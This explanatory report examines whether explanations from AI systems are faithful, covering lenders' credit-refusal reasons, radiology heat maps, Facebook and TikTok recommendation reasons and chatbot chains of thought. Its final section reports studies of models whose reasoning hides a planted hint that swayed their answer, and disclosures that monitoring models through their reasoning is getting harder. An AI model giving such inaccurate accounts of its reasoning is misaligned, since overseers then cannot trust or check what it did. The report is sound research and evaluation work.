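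This makes vague letters safer than specific ones. If a model like Upstart's lowers an applicant's score for unusually low card balances, a letter that gives only "card balances" as the reason is still accurate.

Lenders produce the letters in two steps. A tool first identifies the inputs that raised the applicant's predicted risk, and the lender then translates them into reason codes, which are stock phrases such as "length of employment". The lender can take these from the CFPB's sample list or write its own. According to Blattner and Spiess, lenders use broad codes partly because they are less likely to cause trouble with regulators and partly because they reveal less to competitors. So at least some lenders keep their reasons vague for commercial benefit, though a vague reason can still be true.

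The CFPB set out its expectations in two circulars. In the first, issued in 2022, it said that lenders could not use the complexity of their models as an excuse, and that those relying on post-hoc explanations had to be able to validate the explanations' accuracy. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy overview, notes that this circular did not specify an explanation technique, a validation method or an accuracy threshold.

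Under the second circular, issued in September 2023, the sample list gave a lender no protection if the real reason was not on it. In one of the circular's examples, reported by the payments news site PYMNTS, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of how they spend must name the specific behaviour, because "purchasing history" is too general. Banks could have learned of the circular the day it came out, when the American Bankers Association's news service covered it in ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB issues guidance on notifying applicants of credit denials when using AI* (2023). The article's first sentence included the requirement that reasons be accurate and specific even when a complex algorithm had made the decision.

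Some questions about accuracy remained open. Suppose a model penalizes late mortgage payments far more when the applicant owes $200,000 than when they owe $50,000. FinRegLab asks whether the notice must mention the combination or can simply say "late mortgage payments". Mentioning the balance would describe the model more accurately, but it might lead the applicant to pay down the mortgage while falling behind on other loans.

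### What the examiners found

The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes recent inspections of car lenders that use machine-learning models, some with more than a thousand inputs. Examiners found that the lenders had not done enough to ensure that their refusal notices complied with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a model's score led to the refusal. The lenders had also not validated that their selection process gave accurate results, and the examiners told them to test and validate it. The lenders rewrote their policies and submitted reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing at publication.

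The CFPB did not report that any particular reason was false, so the finding is narrower than it may sound. Its staff had the skills to investigate. In inspections of credit card lenders described in the same publication, they used open-source software to build alternative versions of the lenders' models and compared the results for different racial groups. The publication describes no comparable experiment in its account of the car lenders' notices. The number of lenders at fault is also unclear, because the CFPB uses the plural "institutions" to protect their identities, even when a finding may concern only one.

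Even so, this is stronger evidence than a survey, where companies can describe their practices generously. An examiner can ask to see test results, and in this case there were none on whether the reasons were accurate.

Other findings suggest that car lenders neglected many kinds of checks. They kept any input that their analysis suggested might improve predictions, without requiring anyone to assess whether it did or by how much. A lender has nothing to fear from learning which inputs are useful, and it could save money by dropping the rest. A lender that skips this test probably hasn't thought much about the accuracy of its letters either. This points towards indifference, although the findings may come from different lenders.

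The same inspections point to a possible motive for avoiding accurate reasons. Some lenders had identified the inputs that best predicted protected characteristics such as race, and had kept using them without clear evidence of a business need. An accurate notice naming one of those inputs could prompt a discrimination complaint. The CFPB does not suggest that any lender left its reasons untested to avoid such complaints.

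The published consequences were mild. The CFPB mentions no fine for the untested notices and no instruction to correct old letters. If a lender puts off a $50,000 check, and the worst that can happen is a 10% chance that an examiner orders it to run the check later, waiting costs $5,000 on average, so it is cheaper to wait until somebody asks. In practice, an inspection also takes staff time and damages goodwill, and examiners can refer a case to the CFPB's enforcement office. The people Black and colleagues interviewed clearly feared examiners, so lenders must expect some consequences beyond the order itself.

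### Enforcement after January 2025

The CFPB withdrew both circulars later in 2025. Its 2026 changes to Regulation B removed liability for unjustified unequal outcomes but kept the duty to give reasons. The accuracy requirement also survived, because it comes from the commentary and not from the circulars. But the 2022 circular had stated explicitly that lenders must be able to validate post-hoc explanations. Lenders now have to infer that duty from the accuracy requirement, so a company that doesn't want to test its explanations can more easily argue that it doesn't have to.

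In August 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked what explainability standards Congress or regulators should set for AI in lending and housing. The National Consumer Law Center (2026), which campaigns for consumers' legal rights, replied that policymakers should hold lenders accountable for explaining refusals, and pointed out that federal law already required lenders to give specific reasons for decisions made with AI.

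*Fed's Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reported in July that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, wanted to let banks decide for themselves how best to use new technology. In September, the former central banker Patrick Harker took a different view in an opinion piece, *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026). He wrote that recent federal guidance stopped short of setting rules for banks' use of AI, but that examiners already have tools for making sure the systems operate safely.

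Then in November Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr warned about lenders' use of rent and employment records. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports his concern that such records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders must not consider. The warning was about discrimination, but it could make notices either more or less accurate. A lender that expects questions about rent records has a reason to find out how much they influence its refusals, but it may also become less willing to name them in a notice.

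PYMNTS adds that a lender must identify the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to a refusal. An applicant who knows that a rental record counted against them, and which company supplied it, can ask for a correction. If the refusal letter wrongly cites card balances, the applicant has no reason to check the rental record.

PYMNTS also reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, is giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI. The framework could matter more than any speech because, as Black and colleagues found, lenders concentrate on the tests examiners ask about. It would not cover finance companies that aren't banks, since the OCC does not supervise them.

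Applicants can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but they first need grounds to suspect that a letter is wrong, and a sensible-sounding reason gives them none. With the circulars gone, lenders face less external pressure to test their explanation tools than they did at the start of 2025. Whether a lender should test its tool anyway depends largely on how likely the tool is to give inaccurate reasons.

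### A test of the tools on sale

FinRegLab and two Stanford finance and technology researchers, Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess, had already investigated this in what they believed was the only public, independent evaluation of commercial explanation tools designed around US lending rules. They updated their results in July 2023. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard's Center for Inclusive Growth and the investment firm Flourish Ventures supported the work. Seven companies joined: Arthur, Fiddler, H2O.ai, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. Six participated in the adverse action notice work. Five of those gave reasons for refusals, while the sixth only suggested how applicants could win approval.

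The researchers used records from one of the three national credit bureaus, covering more than 600,000 people who had applied for a credit card in 2011 and 2012. They trained four models to predict default within two years. The two simpler models, a logistic regression and a small neural network, used 44 inputs. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method in which each input contributes separately to the log-odds of default. The two complex models, a larger neural network and an XGBoost model, used all 652 available inputs.

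The researchers set the cut-off for approval at a 10% risk of default and sampled 3,000 applicants whom the XGBoost model would refuse. For each applicant and model, every tool had to identify the four inputs that contributed most to the refusal. The researchers also ran two versions each of the free SHAP and LIME software, bringing the total to nine entries.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two indirect tests to judge whether the answers were right.

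The researchers used a nearest-neighbour test to assess explanations. Suppose a tool attributes a refusal to a missed payment, heavy card use, a short credit history and several recent inquiries. The researchers find the person in the data most similar to the applicant on those four inputs, ignoring all others, and check whether the model would accept that person. If it would, something other than the four inputs must have mattered, so a faithful tool should produce few accepted look-alikes. As a benchmark, the researchers also matched applicants on four randomly chosen inputs.

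This resembles the sufficiency measure, which keeps only the named inputs and checks whether the score stays about the same. Using a real person avoids inventing values for the other inputs. But people who match on four inputs tend to match on related ones too, so a tool could name an input the model barely uses and still do well if that input is usually correlated with one the model relies on.

The perturbation test can catch such a mistake, because changing an input that the model barely uses has little effect. The researchers changed each of the four named inputs, in the applicant's favour where possible, and recorded how far the predicted risk fell. They then made similar changes to four random inputs and to the four inputs most closely correlated with the named ones. If changing the correlated inputs lowered the risk more, the tool had probably picked the wrong inputs from a group of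 similar ones.

### Which tools passed?

The results on the complex models depended mainly on how the tools ranked the inputs. SHAP gives a positive number to an input that raised the applicant's predicted risk and a negative number to one that lowered it. Three companies and one of the free versions chose the inputs with the four largest positive numbers, which the researchers call ranking by raw SHAP values. Another company and two free versions used LIME. The table gives each group's average. A low share of accepted look-alikes and a large fall in risk are both good signs.

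| | Complex models: look-alikes accepted | Complex models: change in predicted risk | Logistic regression: look-alikes accepted | Logistic regression: change in predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw SHAP (4 tools) | 4% | −4 points | 9% | −7 points |
| LIME (3 tools) | 28% | +1 point | 18% | −12 points |
| Random inputs | 33% | 0 points | 27% | +1 point |

The complex models accepted at most 6% of the look-alikes for each of the four tools that used raw SHAP values. All four tools beat random inputs and closely correlated inputs in every comparison. LIME did only slightly better than random inputs. It beat them in 78% of comparisons in the nearest-neighbour test and 56% in the perturbation test, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

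On average, changing the inputs that LIME named raised the predicted risk slightly. The main version of the test sometimes worsened an input that could not improve any further, which might explain the increase, but a version that left such inputs alone gave similar results.

The remaining company and the other free version also used SHAP, but they ranked inputs by absolute size, ignoring the plus or minus sign. This can put a strong point in the applicant's favour on the list of reasons for refusing them. The $92,000 applicant received an explanation of this kind. In the nearest-neighbour test on the complex models, the model accepted between 15% and 24% of the look-alikes for these two.

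Fixing this weakness takes little expertise, because the tool only has to sort the same numbers differently. A buyer also learns little from the name of a method. Both kinds of tool would have met a tender that required SHAP, and both would have satisfied an evaluator who relied on the full marks that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for faithfulness.

### A tool can pass on the wrong model

LIME did much better on the logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess suggest this is because LIME explains each decision with a simple linear formula, which suits a simple model far better than one with hundreds of interacting inputs. LIME beat the tools that ranked by raw SHAP values in the perturbation test but still lost to them in the nearest-neighbour test. So two reasonable measures of faithfulness ranked real tools in opposite orders, as they did for the model that Shanklin and colleagues invented.

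This could easily mislead a lender, which might test LIME on its old scoring model, find that the reasons hold up, and keep the tool when it switches to a more complex model. Even if done in good faith, the test would be little evidence that the reasons in the lender's new letters were accurate. A useful validation has to use the model that makes the decisions, and the lender has to repeat it when that model changes.

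Four of the companies also supplied their own models, so some of them could explain a system they had designed. The researchers ran the perturbation test on five of these models and could compare the named inputs with their closest correlates for four. The named inputs had the larger effect in 62% of comparisons for the weakest model and in all of them for the strongest. A vendor that builds both the model and its explanation therefore doesn't necessarily name the right inputs.

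### Two good tools can write different letters

The tools that ranked by raw SHAP values often gave different reasons from one another. On the complex models, two of these tools shared, on average, 1.8 of their four inputs. Two LIME tools shared an average of 0.3, so a lender that switched from one to another might send the same applicant an almost completely different list of reasons.

Blattner and Spiess attribute much of the disagreement among the better tools to inputs that carry similar information. For example, one tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late. The lender would probably write "late mortgage payments" on the notice in both cases.

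Their figures support this only in part. When they sorted the inputs into 14 types, such as credit limits and loan balances, the number of shared reasons rose from 1.8 to about 2.3 out of four. Sorting by loan product instead raised it to 3.1, but that scheme had only four categories, which makes agreement much easier. Across all pairs of tools, good and bad, the average number of shared reasons under that scheme was 3.5. Categories this broad can make a poor tool appear to agree with a good one.

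Tools that passed the tests still gave partly different reasons, so a bank could pick the one whose reasons suited it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a bank will usually find a defensible explanation that suits it. There is no evidence that any lender chose a tool this way, but it would be hard to detect, since an examiner who tested the chosen tool would get a good result.

The tests also support the earlier warning that accurate reasons may be poor advice. Even with the best tool, changing the four named inputs brought only 15% of the refused applicants under the 10% cut-off on the complex models. Each of the 652 inputs had a small effect, and many applicants were far above the cut-off. When the researchers asked companies for realistic ways to win approval within a year, the suggested changes often failed unless there were very many of them or they were impractically large. Groups of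 related inputs offered more plausible routes. For instance, an applicant who pays off a card improves several entries in their file at once.

### What the test could not tell a buyer

Blattner and Spiess note that, without knowing the true reasons, they can say that one tool did better than another, or better than chance, but not that it found the four most important inputs. Their models also went through much less testing and revision than a lender's would. Several companies did tasks that differed from their usual client work, so a weak result does not prove that the product a lender buys is equally weak.

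The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs. As a result, the companies could not apply everything they knew about credit, and nobody could test how a tool's findings are translated into the reason codes in a letter. Few of the companies offered to do this translation, so lenders often have to do it themselves. A bank could buy one of the best tools in the study and still send false letters if the translation went wrong, as it did in the $92,000 case.

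The most frustrating limitation for a buyer was that the results were anonymous. The researchers masked the companies' identities, and changed the masks from one part of the report to another, to protect the companies and their methods. This may have been necessary to persuade them to take part. Buyers were in much the same position as the customers in Akerlof's used-car market, who know that some of the cars are bad but not which ones. Vendors with weak results lost no sales, and those with strong results could not point to their names at the top of a list, although Zest AI has used the study in its marketing.

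Buyers could still have used the findings. The report describes how each group of tools worked, so a lender could have asked its vendor whether its tool used SHAP or LIME and how the tool ranked the results. The lender could also have run the same tests itself. Most lenders hold thousands of past applications, and the nearest-neighbour test needs only those records, the tool's reasons and the model's scores. Changing four inputs one at a time for each of 3,000 applicants would take 12,000 runs of the model, which is little work for a system that scores applications in seconds.

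The study therefore left lenders with one less excuse for not validating their reasons. FinRegLab offered the tests as a starting point for lenders and regulators, and officials from state and federal agencies had attended the project's meetings as observers. Yet when the CFPB told the car lenders to validate their reasons, it did not specify in its published account which tests they should run. A test published by the CFPB might have become an industry standard, as its method for estimating applicants' race did.

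### Good tools that nobody had checked

The FinRegLab results suggest that the market has not driven out faithful explanations. Three of the five companies that supplied reasons were in the stronger group and offered tools that did well on complex models. Free software did about as well as the commercial tools, so lenders did not have to pay more for accuracy, at least at this first step. If buyers strongly preferred inaccurate tools, we might expect fewer good ones on sale.

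But companies that suspected their tools were poor had a reason to stay out of the study, so three out of five may make the market look better than it was. The study also doesn't show how many customers each tool had, so the stronger tools could have had most of the market or hardly any of it.

The other two companies' tools were noticeably weaker on complex models, so a lender that chose among the five at random would have had a 40% chance of getting a weaker one. This happens to match the illustrative risk of an unfaithful tool in the earlier formula, but a tool that did worse in these tests is not necessarily unfaithful by every standard. The risk is still high enough to justify a few days' work by an analyst.

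The car lenders had not done that work, or had no records of it. The CFPB does not say what software they used, and the software may have given accurate reasons even if nobody verified them. But if the lenders hadn't tested it, applicants who got accurate reasons were lucky, because the lenders would have sent out a weak tool's reasons in the same way.

The inspections and the test are consistent with a market that neither rewards nor penalizes faithfulness. Both good and bad tools were on sale, and at least some lenders had not found out which kind they had. At least one lender took more interest, since researchers at Wells Fargo had designed their own procedure for choosing reasons.

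The evidence is much weaker on whether some lenders actively avoid accurate reasons. To test this, researchers would need to know which tool each lender bought, what it paid, and how much its model relied on inputs the lender would rather not name. Neither the CFPB nor FinRegLab published this information. The car lenders' response to the examiners counts slightly against active avoidance, because they updated their policies and submitted reports on the work after the examiners told them to validate their reasons. A lender with a lot to hide might have resisted, although it might also have written a reassuring report.

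## What have audits found in medical image products and on social platforms?

The CFPB's examiners found lenders that had not tested the reasons they gave for refusing credit, but the examiners did not report whether those reasons were false. Researchers in two other industries have come closer to answering that question. They have tested the coloured maps that radiology software lays over a scan to show what led to its finding, and the reasons Facebook and TikTok give users for showing them an ad or a video.

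### Why the finding comes with a heat map

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* explains why developers add saliency maps, or heat maps, to software that reads scans. A doctor who can't tell how the software reached a diagnosis may distrust it and stop using it, or may trust it too much. The map is supposed to show whether the model focused on the same part of the image as the doctor would have.

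Hospitals won't keep paying for a tool that radiologists refuse to use, so vendors have a commercial reason to include a saliency map. But radiologists can only compare the map with their own reading of the scan, which tests whether the map is plausible.

Researchers often use the same standard. *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging* asked 26 medical experts to judge maps made with LIME and with Grad-CAM, a popular method that highlights broad regions. The criteria were clinical relevance, comprehensibility and confidence. The experts thought both methods did reasonably well and mostly preferred Grad-CAM, but they were neutral on whether the maps had increased their trust in AI. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, defines explainability as providing explanations that physicians can understand. Its definitions of six other terms,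 including transparency and reliability, don't cover whether an explanation matches what the model did.

### Do the maps mark the right place?

The article from Harvard Medical School describes an audit of seven mapping methods, led by Pranav Rajpurkar, Matthew Lungren and Adriel Saporta and published in 2022. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, on a test set of 668 chest X-rays. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. The researchers scored the maps and the second group's outlines against the first group's. One score measured how much the marked areas overlapped, and the other recorded whether the most highlighted point fell inside the first group's outline.

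Grad-CAM did best overall, but its maps scored on average 24% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29% worse on the single point. For lung lesions, which are often small, overlap was 76% worse. The maps scored better than the radiologists on overlap for two conditions, including consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung.

The oddest result was that the model excelled at recognising X-rays that contained pacemakers, tubes or other medical devices, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. The model scored 0.969 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well it separated these X-rays from others. Low resolution may be partly to blame for the misplaced bright points. Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretches over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covers a square about 143 pixels wide.

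This doesn't prove that the maps were unfaithful. If the model recognised pacemakers from something else in the image, a faithful map would have missed the pacemaker too. If the model relied on the pacemaker, the map was wrong, and a hospital that trusted it might have rejected a good model. The researchers could not tell which had happened because they compared the maps with radiologists' outlines, not with the model's behaviour.

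In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) ran four tests on eight methods of producing saliency maps. They checked whether a map located the abnormality in an image, whether it changed when they scrambled the model's parameters, whether it stayed similar when they retrained the same model, and whether a model with a different design produced a similar map. Every method failed at least one test.

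Maps of three-dimensional scans can be even less accurate. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps from a conventional model without knowing which system had made them. Only 37 highlighted the slice of the scan that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The researchers were introducing their own new model, and the radiologist preferred its attention maps, which show how strongly the model weighted each part of the scan.

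### Do the maps match the model?

Poolpol and colleagues used this newer type of model in their breast MRI study. The model's attention maps did better than random regions but clearly worse than the two best methods, so they contained only some information about what the model used.

Attention maps are also not specific to a diagnosis, which a radiologist could not tell by looking at them. The map beside the word "malignant" would look the same if it were meant to explain why the software had not chosen "benign". The two best methods produce a separate map for each diagnosis. They scored about equally well, but their maps of scans without a lesion looked noticeably different, so a hospital that picked the method with tidier maps would be choosing on appearance alone.

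In the newest chest X-ray audit, *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model, and several other models that answer written questions about an image. They divided each X-ray into 256 squares, hid one square at a time behind a plain grey patch, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer weakened. They then compared the resulting map of which squares mattered with the model's attention map.

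For MedGemma, the correlation between the two was between −0.05 and −0.17, so the highlighted squares mattered slightly less than the others. On a second set of X-rays, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.05 to 0.06. In both cases, the attention maps gave almost no indication of which parts of the image had affected the answer. The maps were also poor at locating disease. On one measure of how well they covered the boxes that radiologists had drawn around findings, the basic version of MedGemma scored 0.037, compared with 0.042 to 0.052 for boxes placed elsewhere.

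Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time when it received the question without the X-ray. Hiding parts of the image also had little effect. A heat map beside one of its answers would suggest that the answer was based on the patient's lungs, when it mostly did not depend on the image.

Sadanandan and Behzadan report that two older-style models, built only to classify chest X-rays, passed their checks, which they take as evidence that the tests can identify a good map. The contrast with MedGemma is less sharp than this suggests, because one classifier placed 21% of its map inside the radiologists' outlines, about the same as the best MedGemma result. The classifiers passed because their maps matched the outlines better than chance and because one did slightly better than random in a test that gradually revealed the image. The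 paper doesn't report a correlation for the classifiers like the one MedGemma failed.

All of these audits tested research models. Vendors of chest X-ray software use similar maps in their products, but a product may use a different model, a different method or a better-tuned version of the same one. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, came closer to testing a product by using a research prototype supplied by a commercial vendor. Without knowing the details of the vendor's model, they made subtle changes to chest X-rays that lowered its accuracy on a standard measure by 8.6% but left its heat maps the same. When they showed two radiologists pairs of X-rays and asked them to find the altered ones, the radiologists were right less than 45% of the time.

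An unchanged map suggests a problem, but it could still be partly right, because a model can use the same patch of lung to make a different prediction. The result shows that a radiologist could receive a worse prediction with an equally reassuring map and have no way of noticing. It does not show how often maps mislead in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the changes to cause failures.

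### Where to look and why

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanations are unlikely to help doctors make decisions about individual patients. For example, a radiologist who sees a faint shadow in the highlighted part of a lung will naturally assume that the model's prediction was based on the shadow, but it may have been based on the edge of a rib. Ghassemi and colleagues prefer thorough testing of the model's predictions, and they warn against making explanations a requirement for clinical use.

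In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against this and other criticisms, but they largely concede the point for images, where a single pixel has no meaning. They think explanations work better for patient records, because a doctor knows what a glucose level means and can judge whether an explanation that cites it makes sense. But the doctor is still judging plausibility, and a false explanation that cites glucose can also seem plausible.

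A persuasive explanation can do harm when the model is wrong. *Proto-Caps* describes an experiment in which six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with help from an AI system that scored features of each nodule and, in some cases, showed similar examples. These explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the system was right and more likely to err when it was wrong. The radiologists said the explanations matched their own criteria, which may be why the explanations were so convincing. The experiment was small and did not use heat maps, but a heat map that highlights a believable spot could easily have the same effect.

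A map that doesn't explain anything can still be useful if it shows radiologists where to look and leaves them to decide what is there. Poolpol and colleagues cite *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) as a case where radiologists found attention maps useful. This is a good reason to mark scans but a weak one to use saliency maps to do it. To locate a disease, Arun and colleagues recommend using a model trained to detect or outline it. Radiologists can check a marked location by looking at the scan, but a claim about what went on inside the model is much harder to check. A vendor that offers a map both to locate disease and to explain the model should therefore have to test it for each use.

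Heat maps can also help the people who build or buy a model. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* used them to look for shortcuts, which are features that happen to occur with a disease in the training data but have nothing to do with it. The Grad-CAM maps mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart. A finer-grained method also highlighted heart monitor wires, tubes and writing on the X-rays, suggesting that the model might be using them. A careful hospital should want to see this before it buys, but showing it could lose the vendor a sale. A vendor that showed only the coarser maps would have given the hospital less warning.

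Device regulation does not remove the need to check whether heat maps are faithful. Cinà and colleagues note that European device rules and international standards regulate how users are trained, and that current rules often lead to thorough evaluation of medical AI. Training can teach radiologists that heat maps are sometimes wrong, but not how to tell which ones are. A clinical trial can show whether radiologists make better diagnoses with the software, but the maps could be unfaithful even if diagnoses improve.

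### Facebook's reasons for showing an ad

Auditors of Facebook, unlike those in radiology, could set up tests in which they knew the right answer. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought their own ads, so they knew which people they had asked Facebook to target. Thirty-five volunteers installed a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and the explanation Facebook gave behind the button "Why am I seeing this?". The researchers ran 135 campaigns, of which 96 reached at least one volunteer and produced 254 explanations.

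In 79 campaigns, the researchers targeted people who had two or three characteristics at once. Facebook's explanations never named more than one. When the characteristics were of the same type, such as two interests, the explanation always named the more common one. For example, an ad aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) would cite video games.

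This is nearly the opposite of what a user needs, because the rarer characteristic better explains why they, and not someone else, got the ad. It also lets advertisers hide their targeting. If an advertiser targeted people with a sensitive interest and added a second interest that nearly everybody has, the explanation would probably mention only the second. Facebook also seemed to prioritise characteristics by type, with demographics first and behaviour last. In three campaigns that excluded people with a certain characteristic, the explanations did not mention the exclusion.

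Some explanations included reasons that the researchers had not chosen. In 65 campaigns they did not specify a location, yet every explanation stated that the advertiser might be trying to reach people in or near the user's location. Andreou and colleagues call this misleading but not incorrect, because Facebook had written that there "may" be other reasons. They suspect that Facebook's software filled in the user's location automatically, and do not think the company meant to mislead anyone.

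Facebook disclosed just as little about data it got from other companies. An advertiser could target people by their income or wealth, using data from a broker such as Acxiom. Facebook would tell the user that the audience was based on Acxiom's data, but not what information it contained about them. A separate page listed the interests Facebook had inferred about each user, and about 97% of the explanations for those interests were vague. For instance, Facebook might tell a user that they had liked a page related to an interest without naming the page.

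Facebook already had the advertiser's choices in its system as a short list, so it could easily have shown users the whole list. A bank with a complex credit model, by contrast, has to estimate which inputs mattered. Facebook had a reasonable motive for being brief, because users might not read a long explanation, but that doesn't explain why it named the most common characteristic and left out the rarest. Advertisers, who pay Facebook, might prefer not to have their targeting revealed, but the study contains no evidence that this influenced the design.

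The audit covered only what the advertiser had asked for. Whether a particular user saw an ad also depended on an auction and on Facebook's matching system, which the researchers left for later work. Matching has since become more important, because new privacy rules and Apple's limits on tracking have reduced the data available for targeting, and Meta, Facebook's parent company, now relies more on AI to find the audience for an ad. If an advertiser specifies little beyond a country and an age range, the user would learn very little from even a complete list of the advertiser's choices. A faithful explanation would have to describe Meta's model, and outsiders can't learn how it works by buying ads.

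### Comments that nobody made

TikTok introduced a feature meant to explain why the app recommended a particular video. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes the company's announcement and calls the feature a good but limited step. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) tested the feature with automated accounts they controlled, so they had a full record of what each account had watched, liked and written.

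TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account that had never commented on anything. The researchers found that many other explanations also conflicted with what the accounts had done. Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", appeared in every explanation.

The method can only catch some kinds of false explanation. An explanation that cites a nonexistent comment must be wrong. But a video can be popular in a country without that being the reason TikTok recommended it, and the auditors could not check because they had no access to the recommendation system. Generic reasons are therefore the safest for TikTok to give, as vague reasons are for lenders. The true share of unfaithful explanations could be well above the share auditors can prove.

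Audits like this also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of TikTok's recommendations after three years and found that the system had changed significantly. Repeating them took about nine months of one person's work. The choice of measure alone could produce completely different findings. The researchers obtained TikTok's own records of their accounts under European data protection law, and these suggested that its system sometimes ignored likes and follows from automated accounts. That could distort some audits, but it can't explain the false comments, since ignoring an account's activity would not create a comment the account never made. The 34% figure may no longer be accurate, however, and would need a new test.

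More recent work on TikTok has focused on other matters. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on large online platforms, has encouraged researchers to examine whether companies meet their obligations. *AI Auditology D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes an audit of the ads that TikTok shows to minors. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) tested the controls that let users change their feeds. Neither study was designed to check whether TikTok's stated reasons were true. Researchers could check this with fairly little work by comparing the reasons with the activity records that users can request, for both real users and automated accounts.

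### Who could notice a mistake?

| | Heat map on a scan | Reason for an ad | Reason for a video |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who pays for it?** | The hospital, as part of the software | Advertisers, indirectly | Advertisers, indirectly |
| **Who sees it?** | The radiologist | The user | The user |
| **What can that person check?** | Whether the map marks a sensible place | Whether the stated characteristic fits them | Whether they did what it mentions |
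| **Who could show that it is false?** | Anyone able to run the model on altered scans | The platform or the advertiser | The platform, and sometimes the user |

Hospitals look more like ordinary customers than banks do, because the people who read the explanations work for the organisation that bought them. If the maps are poor, radiologists can complain and the hospital can switch vendors. But radiologists will complain about maps that look wrong, so the vendor has a reason to make the maps look right. A faithful map that highlighted a monitor wire might draw more complaints than an unfaithful one that highlighted the lung, even if the faithful map revealed a real fault. There is no evidence that vendors have chosen methods for this reason, and a hospital that understood what the faithful map showed would be grateful for it.

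TikTok users can spot some errors more easily, since anyone who never comments knows that a reason citing their comments is false. But they have little power to get these errors fixed, because they don't pay for the explanation and few would give up the app over one wrong line in a menu they rarely open. On Facebook, the advertiser knows whether the explanation leaves out part of its targeting, and as a paying customer it could ask for a fuller one, but it has no obvious reason to ask and may have good reasons not to.

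## Are chatbots rewarded for convincing reasons and citations?

Chatbot subscribers read the explanations they pay for, and can cancel if they catch the chatbot giving a false reason. By contrast, a borrower who is refused a loan didn't choose the bank's software, and Facebook's users don't pay for the reasons they're given for seeing an ad. Chatbot users also rate answers, and developers can train on the ratings, so users' preferences may affect the explanations as well as sales.

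### What a chatbot shows with its answer

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord can keep her deposit. The model first writes out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought. The vendor may show her a summary of this text, followed by an answer with links to web pages. If she then asks why the chatbot gave that answer, it writes a reason.

The model wrote that reason last, so the reason can't have contributed to the answer. The chain of thought came earlier, so it could have shaped the answer, and on a hard question the model may have needed it. But a model can also settle on an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. The summary can introduce further error by omitting the line that mattered, and the tenant can't compare it with the original. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) gives two reasons why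 developers keep the full text private: competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information.

A citation indicates that a web page supports a sentence, but not where the sentence came from. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, mention a method that edits finished text to match and cite evidence found afterwards. Such a citation can be accurate even though the page played no part in the original answer. The tenant probably won't mind, since she wants to know the law and can open the page.

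Developers have reported in their own documents that a model's chain of thought can be hallucinated or hard to monitor. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, which covers two models that label text according to a written policy, lists "Hallucinated chains of thought" among its safety challenges. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its new model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", meaning that misbehaviour had become harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. The model could also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Davies and Bearman collected these statements in an audit of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They looked for five indicators,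 including a faithfulness score, and no developer reported all five.

### A hint from a professor

Researchers can test a chain of thought by planting a reason for an answer in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 publicly downloadable models this way. He asked each model 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If a model switched from A to C, he counted the hint as having influenced it. Another AI model then judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

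Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by model, with no strong link to model size. Some of the switches may have been chance, because a model whose answers vary between runs will sometimes give the hinted one anyway. Its reasoning would then look unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect.

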